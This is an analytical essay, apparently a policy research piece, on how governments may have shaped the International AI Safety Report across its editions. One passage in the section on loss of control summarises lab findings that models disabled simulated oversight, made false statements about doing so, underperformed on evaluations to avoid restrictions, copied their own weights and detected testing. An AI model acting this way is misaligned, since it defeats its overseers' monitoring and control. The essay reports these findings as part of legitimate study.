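The UK never presented itself as the permanent host. Under the February 2024 rules, the Secretariat was to explore options for continuing after 2024, ideally with an announcement before the first full report came out. In January 2025 the UK government promised to keep providing the Secretariat until there was a permanent home, but set no deadline. According to the accompanying press release, several discussions would inform the choice, including those under the Global Digital Compact (a UN agreement on digital cooperation) and those in the network of national AI safety institutes.

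The arrangement was the same a year later. The Crown still owned the copyright, although the 2024 rules provided for Crown copyright only in the first two publications.

By early December 2026 there was no sign of a public announcement naming a third edition, its Chair or a new host. The UK had confirmed Bengio as Chair only "for 2025", though he stayed until the second full report came out in February 2026. The next summit will take place in Geneva in 2027, and *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, from the Swiss communications office (BAKOM), describes the preparations. Each of the three main editions came out shortly before a summit, so Geneva would be the natural occasion for another. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, a year before publication. On the same timetable, work on a third edition should already be well under way, and someone must be deciding its staff and scope. Either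 that is happening out of public view, or the next edition will be late, be smaller or not appear at all.

The UN is the most obvious alternative host, and Bengio already co-chairs its separate scientific panel on AI. Moving there would end the odd arrangement in which one department reviews the Report and employs the people who handle the reviews. It could also lead governments to renegotiate the rules. Some might accept the current ones, but others could ask for a vote on the Chair or the right to approve the summary. If the Report stays in London, one government could still influence it, though as far as anyone can tell that government has mostly left the text alone.

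## What happened when governments disagreed with the Report?

Two disagreements between a government and the Report are on the public record. In May 2024 Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, recorded two objections in the interim report. In February 2026 the United States, which had commented on drafts, declined to back the second full report. Bengio published both reports anyway. But it is not clear in either case that he refused a government's demand to change a particular finding, which would be the hardest test of his authority as Chair.

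### Ireland's two objections

Bengio printed both Irish objections on page 86 of the interim report, under the heading "Differing views". All 32 nominees had received a near-final draft and the chance to add a note, but only Seoighe, then at Science Foundation Ireland, did so.

One of his objections was that the tone was too negative. He accepted that the draft did not treat the future of AI as fixed, but thought its language could still make humanity's prospects seem bleak whatever anyone did. He argued that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

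Seoighe's objection was more about persuasion than evidence. He did not name a risk that the writers had exaggerated or a study they had misread, so Bengio could not have resolved it by checking a source. If the Report had required unanimity, the writers would have had to keep revising the whole document until Ireland found its tone positive enough. Instead, the rules gave Seoighe a paragraph near the end for his objection, and the published conclusion still lists mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of human control among the worst outcomes.

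He also asked for later editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people receive, and to cover regulatory as well as technical ways of reducing the risks. He wanted them to discuss human rights assessments, which examine how a system could affect people's rights before anyone builds or releases it, and called the absence of these assessments a significant omission.

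Seoighe's objections seem more likely to reflect the views of Irish researchers than a government's effort to protect an industry. He later described himself as a conduit for those researchers. A ministry worried about technology investment might want a more optimistic tone, but it would be unlikely to ask for coverage of more risks and more discussion of regulation.

The complaint about tone shows that a nominee can publish a criticism of the whole document within it, without having to persuade anyone that the criticism is correct. The request about coverage shows that nominees can also use the procedure to make suggestions. But the two entries total fewer than 150 words, written in the clipped third person of meeting minutes ("Noted concern that…"). Bengio printed no reply. His note on the next edition, two pages earlier, promised more on the global "AI divide" and on the environment, but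 did not mention education or human rights.

### Whether the next edition met the requests

The January 2025 edition comes very close to answering Seoighe's concern about tone. The interim report's conclusion had already stated that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. In January, Bengio included the statement that "AI does not happen to us" among the key findings, near the front, and added that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism". Seoighe had worried about exactly that, although no public document connects the new wording to Seoighe's concern.

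The rest of the edition did not become noticeably gentler. One paragraph on its opening pages contains the sentence "The stakes are high" twice. Bengio also added a late note about OpenAI's new o3 model, warning that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. If the passage on fatalism was a concession to Ireland, it was a minor one, because the writers could add it without removing any warning.

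The edition went less far on societal impacts. It covers the manipulation of public opinion, as the interim report did, but has no section on education, and it says it does not try to assess all of AI's possible effects on society. It mentions regulation, including the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act, but does not discuss how different regulatory approaches might affect the speed of AI development.

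The result on human rights is mixed. In its section on risk assessment, the Report criticises the field for often neglecting to analyse risks before a system's design is complete, the stage Seoighe cared about. But human rights assessment is not among the four layers of assessment it sets out, which are model testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), field testing and long-term impact assessment. Seoighe nonetheless said in his 2025 interview that later versions had dealt with Ireland's concern, and he can judge that better than anyone who has not seen the drafts.

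Any gains Ireland made may not have lasted. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list human rights among the broader concerns they leave to other assessments, such as the UN panel's.

### No printed objections since 2024

Neither of the two full reports lists a page of differing views in its contents, but the nominees did not agree with everything. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio and the other contributors, who include the panel, write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

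The text includes some of that disagreement. The same edition reports that some experts find it implausible that humans will lose control of AI within several years, some find it likely, and others think it has a modest probability but deserves attention because it would be so severe. A nominee who holds any of these views has little reason to ask for a footnote.

Bengio may also have settled objections before publication, as he apparently did with Ireland's concern about human rights. Peer review should work this way when the objections are good, but giving in to objections that are merely persistent can reduce a text to what every government will accept. Readers can't tell from the published version which of these happened.

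Some nominees may have disagreed but preferred not to say so publicly. A differing view is printed with the nominee's name and country, which is awkward for a serving official. Commenting privately on a draft takes less courage and may achieve more. By 2026, the written right to have a disagreement printed had also expired.

The lack of printed objections in the two full reports may need no special explanation. One nominee in 32 used the procedure in 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that every later nominee independently had the same 1 in 32 chance of using it. The probability of no printed objection from the 33 nominees in January 2025 is then (31/32)^33, or 35%. For the two full reports together, with 65 places on the panel, it is 13%. Two editions without a printed objection would be only mildly surprising even if nothing about the process had changed, so the lack of objections is weak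 evidence of either agreement or pressure.

### The United States leaves the list

The United States took part for most of the Report's history, including under President Trump. The July 2025 list of the panel advising Bengio includes the new US nominee, Abby Warren. The UK government's second key update, in November, still described a panel from 30 countries, but by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues counted 29.

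These counts suggest, but don't prove, that the United States left during the winter. Thirty was also the number of countries entitled to nominate someone, and the UK had used that figure in July, when two seats were empty.

When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's request for comment. The US government does not seem to have publicly explained its decision in the ten months since.

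The UK government's Principles and Procedures include no step in which governments sign, approve or endorse the Report, so it is unclear what the United States refused to sign. Bengio may have meant that the Secretariat informally asks each government whether it is content to appear in the published list of nominating countries, but no public document describes such a step. The only visible result of the refusal is that the United States is missing from that list.

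According to Bengio and colleagues, a place on that list shows only that a country nominated someone to comment on drafts. But the United States is not on the list, even though it had nominated someone and, by Bengio's account, had given feedback, so the list does not simply record participation.

The more likely explanation for the United States' absence from the list is that appearing on it has a political meaning that the official description leaves out. Washington may instead have withdrawn its nominee by February, in which case the list correctly gives the panel's final membership. But when senior advisers left for Meta or the US AI Safety Institute, the interim report kept them in its credits, with a note explaining the change. The 2026 edition has no such note for the United States.

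Backing therefore seems to mean that a government is willing to be publicly associated with the Report. It does not mean that the government accepts the findings, and the disclaimer explicitly avoids claiming that it does. The British and Indian ministers who wrote forewords to the 2026 edition supported it much more warmly than China did, whose visible contribution is one nominee and a place on the list. Even that limited support helps officials in other countries circulate the Report without seeming to side with Washington or Beijing, though this was easier when both were on the list.

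The omission also leaves readers knowing less about how the text was written. US officials commented on drafts, and some of their comments may have changed the wording, but the 2026 edition's account of its reviewers doesn't mention them. This broke no rule, because the Principles and Procedures require only the names of writers and senior advisers to be published. But it lets a government help shape a draft without being named as a reviewer. Ireland, by contrast, stayed on the panel in 2024 and put its name to its complaints.

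### Objection to the content, or withdrawal from everything?

The United States may have disliked the content of the 2026 edition, or it may have been withdrawing from international arrangements in general. The timing favours the second explanation, since the country left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, weeks before the Report came out. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) describes Trump's orders to withdraw from several global bodies and cut funding for others. It also traces the policy on AI to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which opposed letting international bodies create AI governance frameworks.

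The closest thing to an official explanation came later in February, at the summit in India where the UK government planned to showcase the Report. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke there about "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). This fits a general withdrawal, but it is an awkward reason for refusing the Report, which recommends no policies and has no authority over anyone.

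A general withdrawal also doesn't explain why the same administration appointed a new nominee and commented on drafts. The United States also continued to sign international texts on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint statement on AI opportunity that the United States signed with 34 other countries in June 2026. A White House adviser also spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, where the message was adoption and economic growth. So the US withdrawal was selective, and the Report may have been unwelcome because it was about risk.

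There is less evidence that the United States objected to specific findings. If it had disputed the evidence on cyberattacks, for example, it could have asked for its differing view to be printed, and custom would probably have allowed this even though the rule had lapsed. Tanner and colleagues also describe an executive order of June 2026 under which developers can voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release. The administration presumably created this system because it believes these models carry some security risks, although it may have become more worried between February and June.

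The most likely explanation is that the United States did not want its name on an international document about AI risk, regardless of its wording. This is a guess, and a candid account from even one official could prove it wrong.

### What publication without the United States proves

The episode shows that no state has a veto. If any country could have stopped the Report by refusing its support, it was the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI developers. Bengio would have had to negotiate, delay publication or give up if the rules had required every nominating government to agree. Instead, he published on 3 February, in time for the summit.

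Whether the episode also shows that Bengio resists pressure depends on why US officials left. If they demanded changes to the findings and left because he refused, it is excellent evidence of his independence. If they were leaving anyway, which is more likely, the episode tells us less about him, because he may never have faced a demand that was hard to refuse.

The people behind the Report also seem to care about keeping governments on board. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio said that broader agreement around the world was better, and the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report told journalists that the panel "backed" the edition. In January 2025, Bengio had credited "30 countries" and named the three international organisations separately. A year later, Bengio and colleagues referred to "over 30 countries and international organisations". That is accurate for 32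 nominators, but a hurried reader will take it to mean more than 30 countries, when the number had dropped to 29. The same edition includes the full list, so the drop wasn't hidden, but the phrasing makes the support look as broad as before.

Authors who value support in this way have a reason to soften the text in advance. There is no direct evidence that they did so for the United States. If they did, it did not keep US support, and if the United States objected to international documents of this kind, no amount of softening would have. The authors might conclude that concessions are pointless, or they could equally become more careful with the 29 countries that remain, because a second large departure would look like a trend.

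However, it is easy to overestimate the benefits of government backing. Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting of AI policy specialists in July 2026, five months after the refusal, at which participants credited the Report with helping to bring international forums closer together on the risks. They noted that its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law, and that California's law on reporting AI incidents also draws on the Report. California passed that law in 2025, before the US refusal, so it does not show how legislators treat an edition without US backing. The same participants agreed that US involvement would improve any international forum's chances of making progress. But a legislature, unlike a forum, does not need governments to act together, so it can use a good report whoever has backed it.

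The Report lost some prestige and one reviewer when it lost the United States. A British refusal would be much more disruptive, because the UK supplies most of the Secretariat and Bengio would have to find new staff before he could publish another edition.

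## Has the content moved towards what governments accept?

If governments have shaped the Report in ways that no public document records, the text itself may show it. Findings would become weaker between editions without new evidence to justify it, topics awkward for states would be missing, and the writers would never criticise a state by name. Anyone can check these predictions against the three main editions.

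Some of these signs would be stronger evidence of government influence than others. A review of technical research would rarely criticise a named government, even if no government had seen a draft. If, to use invented numbers, writers under government influence avoided such criticism 95% of the time and independent writers avoided it 75% of the time, its absence would raise the odds of influence by a factor of only about 1.3 (0.95 divided by 0.75). It would be much stronger evidence if the report weakened a finding while the support for that finding grew, because independent writers would rarely have a reason to do that.

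### The topics that disappeared

The interim report covered 13 risks. The January 2025 report covered the same 13, under slightly different names, and added a section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The 2026 edition covers only eight risks, because it drops six of the original 13 and adds one, on human autonomy. The table gives the approximate length of each section, worked out from the contents lists.

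| Topic | Pages in January 2025 | Pages in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Reliability | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | – | 7 |
| Bias | 8 | – |
| Global AI R&D divide | 4 | – |
| Market concentration | 5 | – |
| Environment | 11 | – |
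| Privacy | 5 | – |
| Copyright | 5 | – |
| Open-weight models | 8 | 6 (moved to the chapter on risk management) |

The six dropped sections took up 38 of the 95 pages on risk in the January 2025 report, or 40%. Most of the remaining sections now take up a larger share of the pages on risk. The share on loss of control rose from 11% to 16%, and the share on cyberattacks from 7% to 14%.

Bengio and colleagues use a footnote to give examples of what they left out, but the examples don't include the sections on market concentration and the global R&D divide. A reader has to compare the contents lists to notice that those sections are also gone.

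Both topics are awkward for powerful states. In January 2025 Bengio described AI research and development as concentrated in "a few Western countries and China", and warned that much of the world could become more dependent on them. In the interim report, Bengio went further on market concentration and raised the possibility that AI could become a tool for manipulation and control "by a few companies or governments". This is one of the few places in any edition where governments appear as a possible source of harm to the public.

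The 2026 edition still covers global inequality, but it now emphasises who uses AI and drops the section on who builds it. Near the front, Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government with a large AI industry will find unequal use much easier to discuss, since the obvious remedy is for other countries to use more of that industry's products.

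The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes in a foreword that the 2026 edition covers "concentration of power", but no section has this in its title. Vaishnaw may have been referring to a passage in a section on another topic, or to an earlier outline.

However, these omissions do not suit governments in general. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria all have nominees on the panel and reasons to want the R&D divide covered. Its removal mainly suits the United States, China and a few European countries. Cutting whatever any government disliked could still have produced this result, but it would probably also have removed the discussion of job losses and loss of control, which stayed.

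### Why the scope narrowed

In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio gives three reasons for the new focus on "emerging risks": it followed extensive consultation, it puts rigorous analysis where uncertainty is high, and it avoids duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

The argument from uncertainty is sensible, but the writers applied it unevenly. In January 2025 Bengio listed five kinds of harm as already well established: scams, sexual imagery made without consent or depicting children, biased outputs, unreliability and privacy violations. If the purpose was to leave settled topics to others, the 2026 edition should have dropped all five, but it dropped only bias and privacy. Bengio and colleagues also count some risks that already cause documented harm as "emerging", so the term could include or exclude almost anything.

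Complementing the UN panel is a better reason, though it relied on work the panel had not yet done. Governments had agreed in September 2024 to create the panel, so the people planning the 2026 edition knew it was coming. But the panel had published nothing by February 2026, and readers who wanted an international assessment of AI's environmental impact had to use the 2025 edition.

The reference to consultation explains little, because there is no public account of whom Bengio consulted or what they said. The panel advises on scope, so the governments' nominees were presumably among those he asked. If so, the consultation would itself be how government influence reached the report.

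A rival explanation is that the report followed the priorities of the UK institute that supplies most of its Secretariat. When the UK government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Planning for the 2026 edition began the same month, and that edition dropped bias and gave a larger share of its pages to cyberattacks and biological weapons. These changes give the explanation some support, but the edition also kept its coverage of the labour market and added seven pages on human autonomy, including over-reliance on AI and loneliness among users of companion apps. A scope designed around the institute's new remit would be unlikely to include the labour market or human autonomy.

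Another possible explanation is US politics. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the federal framework for managing AI risks. An edition without sections on bias and the environment would have been easier for the administration to support. But the section on manipulation, the Report's closest topic to misinformation, grew from five pages to seven, and the United States still declined to back the edition.

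UK ministers spent the first half of 2025 in a public dispute with musicians, publishers and the House of Lords over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work. There is no evidence that they asked for copyright to be dropped from the report, but its removal probably suited them.

The narrower scope also matches Bengio's own priorities. His recent research and public statements focus on the danger of losing control of AI, and the 2026 edition lists him at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to develop safer AI systems. He might well have chosen this scope even if no government had been involved. The narrower scope also made the edition about a third shorter, with the conclusion starting on page 146 instead of page 214.

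Most likely, Bengio wanted a shorter report on the risks that worry him most, and the governments closest to the process had no reason to object. This explains dropping copyright better than it explains dropping the R&D divide and market concentration, because control over the most capable models is a frontier issue. If a government influenced the scope, those last two omissions are the most likely to show it.

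### Loss of control

The report's wording is a better test than its scope, because when a topic stays in the report, readers can compare the evidence with how the writers interpreted it. Short extracts show how the three editions treat three subjects in which governments have strong interests.

| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present risk of losing control | "appears negligible" | Existing systems "are not capable of undermining human control" | Current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks" |
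| Open-weight models | No "assessment of the overall impacts of open-source models" | "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies" | "cannot be recalled once released" |
| State-linked hackers | Absent from the section on cyberattacks | "actively exploring AI to survey target systems" | "actively using general-purpose AI in their operations" |

The reassurance about loss of control has become weaker. All three editions state that current systems lack the necessary capabilities, but the word "immediate" in the 2026 edition leaves more room for problems later. The description of expert opinion also changed. The May 2024 edition reported that some experts saw these scenarios as "low-likelihood risks" that deserved attention because of their severity. The January 2025 edition replaced "low-likelihood" with "modest-likelihood". The executive summary of the 2026 edition does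 not mention the split among experts.

One change went the other way. The interim report defines loss of control in terms of "potential future scenarios", while the January 2025 edition calls them "hypothetical", which sounds more sceptical. A nervous government might request a small edit like this. But the same section of the January edition also lists the possible "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" among its key points, so it is not reassuring overall. The 2026 executive summary refers only to "scenarios", without either description.

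These changes broadly follow the evidence. Between the first two editions, Bengio found only "modest" progress in the relevant capabilities. The main new evidence came from an outside research organisation, which tested OpenAI's o1 model and found that it had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, which means pursuing a goal by evading human oversight.

By 2026 there was considerably more to report. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. In other tests, models scored lower than usual on capability evaluations when given information that a high score would lead to restrictions. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server. Models had also become better at detecting when they were being tested,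 which makes safety tests less reliable.

The International AI Safety Report balanced this with evidence that AI agents still failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. All the worrying behaviour occurred in laboratory settings, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Readers may find the balance slightly too alarming or slightly too calm, but the wording became firmer as the evidence did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if governments had pushed to soften the text.

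The choice of statistics is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably complete" some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. In March 2025, well before the edition's December cut-off, the research group METR estimated that a leading model could complete tasks that would take a person about an hour half the time. The half-hour figure presumably uses a stricter standard of success. That is defensible, since few employers would accept a 50% failure rate, but it also gives policymakers a smaller number.

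### Open-weight models

Governments disagree about open-weight models, partly because these models are an opportunity for countries without a leading AI company. French and Chinese developers have released many of the best-known ones, and Vaishnaw's foreword to the 2026 edition calls "responsible openness" essential for India and the Global South. A text written to please governments would therefore be vague about open-weight models.

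Some of the content is unlikely to draw objections from any government. For example, the January 2025 section ends with advice on weighing risks against benefits, where Bengio writes that "there is no single correct answer" and that governments will reach different conclusions according to their priorities. But the Report does not recommend policies, so it had to say roughly this anyway.

The factual claims are much less diplomatic. The same section attributes a significant increase in sexual abuse imagery to the open release of image generators, and names Stable Diffusion. It also reports a new consensus that people should judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that from closed models and other existing technologies. Advocates of openness tend to like this standard because a model only slightly more dangerous than its predecessors easily meets it. Bengio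 immediately points out that many small increases in risk, each acceptable compared with the last, can add up to an unacceptable danger.

The 2026 summary keeps the main warning about open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues credit these models with significant benefits, especially for people with few resources, but write that their safeguards are easier to remove and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace. The wording is milder in one respect, because the January executive summary described some misuse as "difficult or impossible" for the developer to monitor or mitigate, and the new version has no counterpart to "impossible". This may be softening, or it may only result from fitting the topic into three sentences.

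### State-linked cyberattacks

The treatment of hackers who work for states fits the suspicion better than anything else in the text. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that several hacking groups they linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models. Three months later, the interim report's section on cyberattacks did not mention state attackers. Bengio was working to a very tight deadline and gave the subject little more than a page, so haste could explain the omission.

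The January 2025 edition covers the subject in some detail. Bengio writes that state-sponsored groups had used AI to translate technical papers, research satellite communications, fix scripts and help malware escape detection. Much of this matches what Microsoft and OpenAI had described, but the edition leaves out the four countries they had named, and haste does not explain the omission.

The same section mentions Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but not who made it. Journalists and security researchers widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility. Both countries had nominees on the panel, while Iran had none. A technical review could reasonably leave out the attribution, since the example was meant to show that malware can destroy machinery, but the omission leaves Iran, the victim, as the only country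 the section connects with a state cyberattack.

The 2026 edition made a stronger claim about attackers' use of AI but a weaker one about their ties to governments. It changed "exploring" AI to "using" it, which reflects new evidence from AI companies' security teams. It also changed "state-sponsored" to "state-associated", a vaguer term that does not imply that any government paid for or ordered the attacks. In November 2025, within the period the edition covers, Anthropic had attributed a largely automated spying campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but the executive summary by Bengio and colleagues names no country in connection with cyberattacks.

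There is also an innocent explanation for this. It is hard to prove who is behind a cyberattack, AI companies have their own reasons for publicising one, and the word "associated" covers more of the uncertain cases. The executive summary names no AI companies either. Still, the January edition linked a named commercial product to child abuse imagery but did not link a named state to hacking. Three of the four countries in the 2024 accounts had no nominee, so their governments could not have asked for the omission through the panel. The most likely explanation is an unwritten habit of not accusing states, which is normal in government-sponsored documents and needs no request from anyone.

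### Military use and state surveillance

Bengio openly excluded military use from the Report. In the interim report, he notes that armed forces use specialised AI, including in lethal autonomous weapons, and writes that other forums cover such topics. That is true of autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed at the UN since 2014, but it is less convincing for general-purpose AI, the Report's subject, which armed forces can use to analyse intelligence or plan operations. The interim report briefly raises the concern that AI agents might automate military decisions, but neither later edition has a section on military use.

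State surveillance gets even less attention, with no stated reason. The January 2025 section on privacy divides the risks into three groups: leaks of training data, leaks during use, and deliberate harm by "malicious actors". A government that monitors its citizens under its own laws fits none of them well. Bengio mentions "enhanced mass surveillance" in a list of topics needing more research. By contrast, surveillance by employers gets a full paragraph in the labour market section, which describes how software tracks warehouse and call centre workers and harms their wellbeing.

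The 2026 report has no privacy section, so even that brief mention of surveillance is gone. Bengio and colleagues' summary of the human autonomy section, where surveillance might also have fit, instead covers critical thinking, excessive trust in AI and companion apps.

Much of this gap results from the Bletchley Park summit's focus on frontier models. The gap is hard to attribute to a lack of evidence, since there is a large literature on facial recognition and predictive policing, but much of that research concerns specialised AI, which the Report leaves out. The summit's focus would have suited governments that wanted to keep their own use of AI out of the Report, although nothing suggests that the governments at the summit chose it for that reason.

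Governments can also limit the text by keeping evidence secret, even when the writers have editorial freedom. In January 2025 Bengio acknowledged that a full assessment of biological and chemical risks was difficult because much of the relevant research is classified.

### Findings that governments and companies would not welcome

Much of the content is nonetheless inconvenient for the Report's sponsors. The labour market is a good test, because job losses worry almost every government. In January 2025 the International AI Safety Report stated that AI "has the potential to" automate a very wide range of tasks. A year later it stated more firmly that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". It also gave a firmer warning about young workers, citing several studies that had found falling employment among people early in their careers in the occupations most exposed to AI, though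 it noted that research from the United States and Denmark had found no effect on overall employment.

The editions also criticise how governments behave, but never single out a particular government. In the interim report, Bengio warns of a regulatory "race to the bottom", in which countries attract AI companies with lax rules. The January 2025 edition adds that rivalry between countries, evidently meaning the United States and China, can lead them to accept larger risks to stay ahead.

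The report has been no less critical of companies since they began to review drafts. Bengio kept them out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then brought in industry reviewers for the next edition. That edition warns that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems. In 2026, with several leading developers among the reviewers, Bengio and colleagues wrote that developers have incentives to withhold important information and that competition can push them to put speed before safety. They also described most risk management as voluntary. Company reviewers may have had some sentences toned down, but the main criticisms remained.

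### What drafts and comments would add

Even a close comparison of the published editions has limits, partly because different people wrote them. Only 13 of the 33 writers in 2026 had also written for the January 2025 edition, so a change from "state-sponsored" to "state-associated" may only reflect a new writer's habits. Those who had left included Emma Strubell, known for research on AI's energy use, and Chinasa Okolo, who studies AI in the Global South. Their departure could have contributed to the loss of the sections on the environment and the R&D divide, or resulted from it.

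The larger difficulty is that readers see only the published text. If a writer drafted a page on state surveillance and a nominee persuaded Bengio to cut it, the published edition would look the same as if nobody had written it. Comparing editions also cannot detect softening that affected every edition equally.

Drafts and comments together would allow a much better test. Researchers could compare the draft that went to the panel with the published text, mark every claim that the writers weakened, and match each change with the comments that preceded it. Even if 40 of 60 such changes followed comments from government officials, the officials might have been right. It would be more useful to compare how often the writers accepted comments that cited no evidence. If they accepted 30% of those from officials and only 10% of those from the senior advisers and outside reviewers, the difference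 would be hard to explain except by who made the comments.

Even this would miss decisions about scope, because Bengio and his advisers made them before there was a draft to comment on. The 2026 edition gives February to July 2025 as its planning phase. An outline and consultation notes from those months could show who first proposed dropping market concentration and the R&D divide, and whether anyone objected.

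## What does the rule against policy recommendations protect, and what does it cost?

Paragraph 11 of the UK government's published Principles and Procedures requires reports to be "neutral on policy issues" and to make no policy recommendations. The writing team can therefore tell a minister that a safeguard often fails, but not that the minister should require a better one.

The editions word the rule more loosely. In January 2025 Bengio wrote that the Report "does not recommend specific policies", and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that it makes no "specific policy recommendations". The rule itself does not contain the word "specific", which, taken literally, would allow general advice, such as to regulate more. The UK government left the word out on its page for the January edition. The 2026 conclusion has the broadest wording, describing the Report as "not prescriptive about what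 should be done".

These statements are mostly about recommendations. Neutrality is harder to achieve, because a text can favour one side of a dispute without recommending anything.

### Why researchers might want the rule

Whether a government should act on a risk depends on how likely the risk is and how much would be lost by acting needlessly or failing to act. Suppose a government is considering a safety requirement for AI companies. Failing to impose it causes a loss of *L* if the risk is real, and imposing it causes a loss of *C* if the risk is not real. If the probability that the risk is real is *p*, acting is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

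A government that considers a harm nine times as bad as a needless requirement should impose the requirement once the probability of the harm, *p*, passes 10%, while one that considers them equally bad should wait until *p* passes 50%. If the Report put *p* at about 20%, both governments could accept that estimate and make opposite decisions.

Researchers can help estimate *p* and parts of *L* and *C*, such as how many people a cyberattack would affect. But they have no special authority to decide how much a country should mind each kind of mistake, and a recommendation would have to decide that for everyone. In their 2026 conclusion, Bengio and colleagues argue similarly that policymakers can follow their own community's values while working from a common scientific foundation. The nominators include the EU, which regulates general-purpose AI by law, and Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines,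 whose regional guidance on AI is not binding.

The rule also gives nominees less to disagree about. Good studies might persuade the trade official in the earlier example that AI will probably displace many clerical workers. But no study would persuade the official to accept "governments should tax companies that automate clerical work" if the minister opposed the tax. Leaving out recommendations doesn't guarantee a government's support, however, as the US refusal in 2026 showed.

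Bengio had supported a similar idea before the Report existed. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, proposed an international commission to build expert consensus on advanced AI, with a "clear buffer" between the experts and policymakers acting on their states' interests. The working groups would consist mostly of scientists, and the commission might adopt the IPCC's aim of being relevant to policy without prescribing it. The paper also warned that letting governments nominate the experts, as the IPCC does, would be riskier for AI because the field has no discipline as robust as climate science to resist political interests.

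Yet Ho and colleagues expected their commission to assess, among other things, how AI regulation affects innovation. A scientific body can study the effects of policies without recommending any.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. makes a related distinction between issue advocates and honest brokers in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. An issue advocate uses expertise to narrow a decision-maker's choices to the one the advocate prefers, while an honest broker sets out the options and what each would probably achieve. Pielke considers both roles legitimate, but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists present their own preferences as if the science required them.

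Paragraph 11 rules out advocacy but leaves room for the writers to act as honest brokers, which they partly do in the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues list tax credits, public procurement, liability rules and insurance among the ways to encourage investment in society's resilience to AI, but do not compare what each would achieve or cost. This may be because there is little evidence to compare, which they acknowledge for resilience measures in general.

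### What neutrality leaves in and out

A text without recommendations can still contain value judgements, such as the choice to cover emerging risks and drop bias and copyright. Another is the core finding in the 2026 conclusion that current risk management techniques are "improving but insufficient". Whether a technique is sufficient depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, and Bengio and colleagues do not set a level. They report that setting such thresholds remains difficult, and that no established mechanism exists for checking developers' decisions about acceptable risk before a release. The evidence alone therefore cannot establish that the techniques are insufficient, though most readers will probably agree that they are.

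The rule keeps out some fairly uncontroversial advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, recommends that policymakers establish more transparency and reporting by frontier developers because this would greatly help research. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem, that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems. But they write only that researchers and policymakers "have discussed" transparency and incident reporting as possible ways to help. A minister reading this cannot tell whether the writing team found the case for more reporting convincing.

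The Singapore request is mild, and researchers would benefit from it themselves. It doesn't show that they could agree on anything harder, such as when a government should stop a company from training a model.

Others can supply the advice that the Report leaves out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) builds directly on Bengio's work, quotes it at length, and argues that carefully tailored policy can speed up the production of evidence. This arrangement suits California, which can commission its own report. A small ministry with no AI specialists may have to work out the policy implications by itself, so the lack of recommendations is probably hardest on the governments that most need help.

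### The "evidence dilemma"

The passage that the California report quotes describes what Bengio calls the "evidence dilemma", and the 2026 edition's stated main aim is to help policymakers with it. The dilemma starts from two factual claims: AI systems are improving rapidly, and evidence about their risks is slow to emerge. If both are true, governments will have to make some decisions on weak evidence, which is still a description rather than a policy recommendation.

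Bengio and colleagues then warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to serious harm. Both can happen, so this is still description, but the framing now affects how each option looks. Hardly anyone demands conclusive data before making policy, so this is an extreme version of the case for waiting. The case for acting is also put in a form that is hard to defend, since acting "too early" is a mistake by definition.

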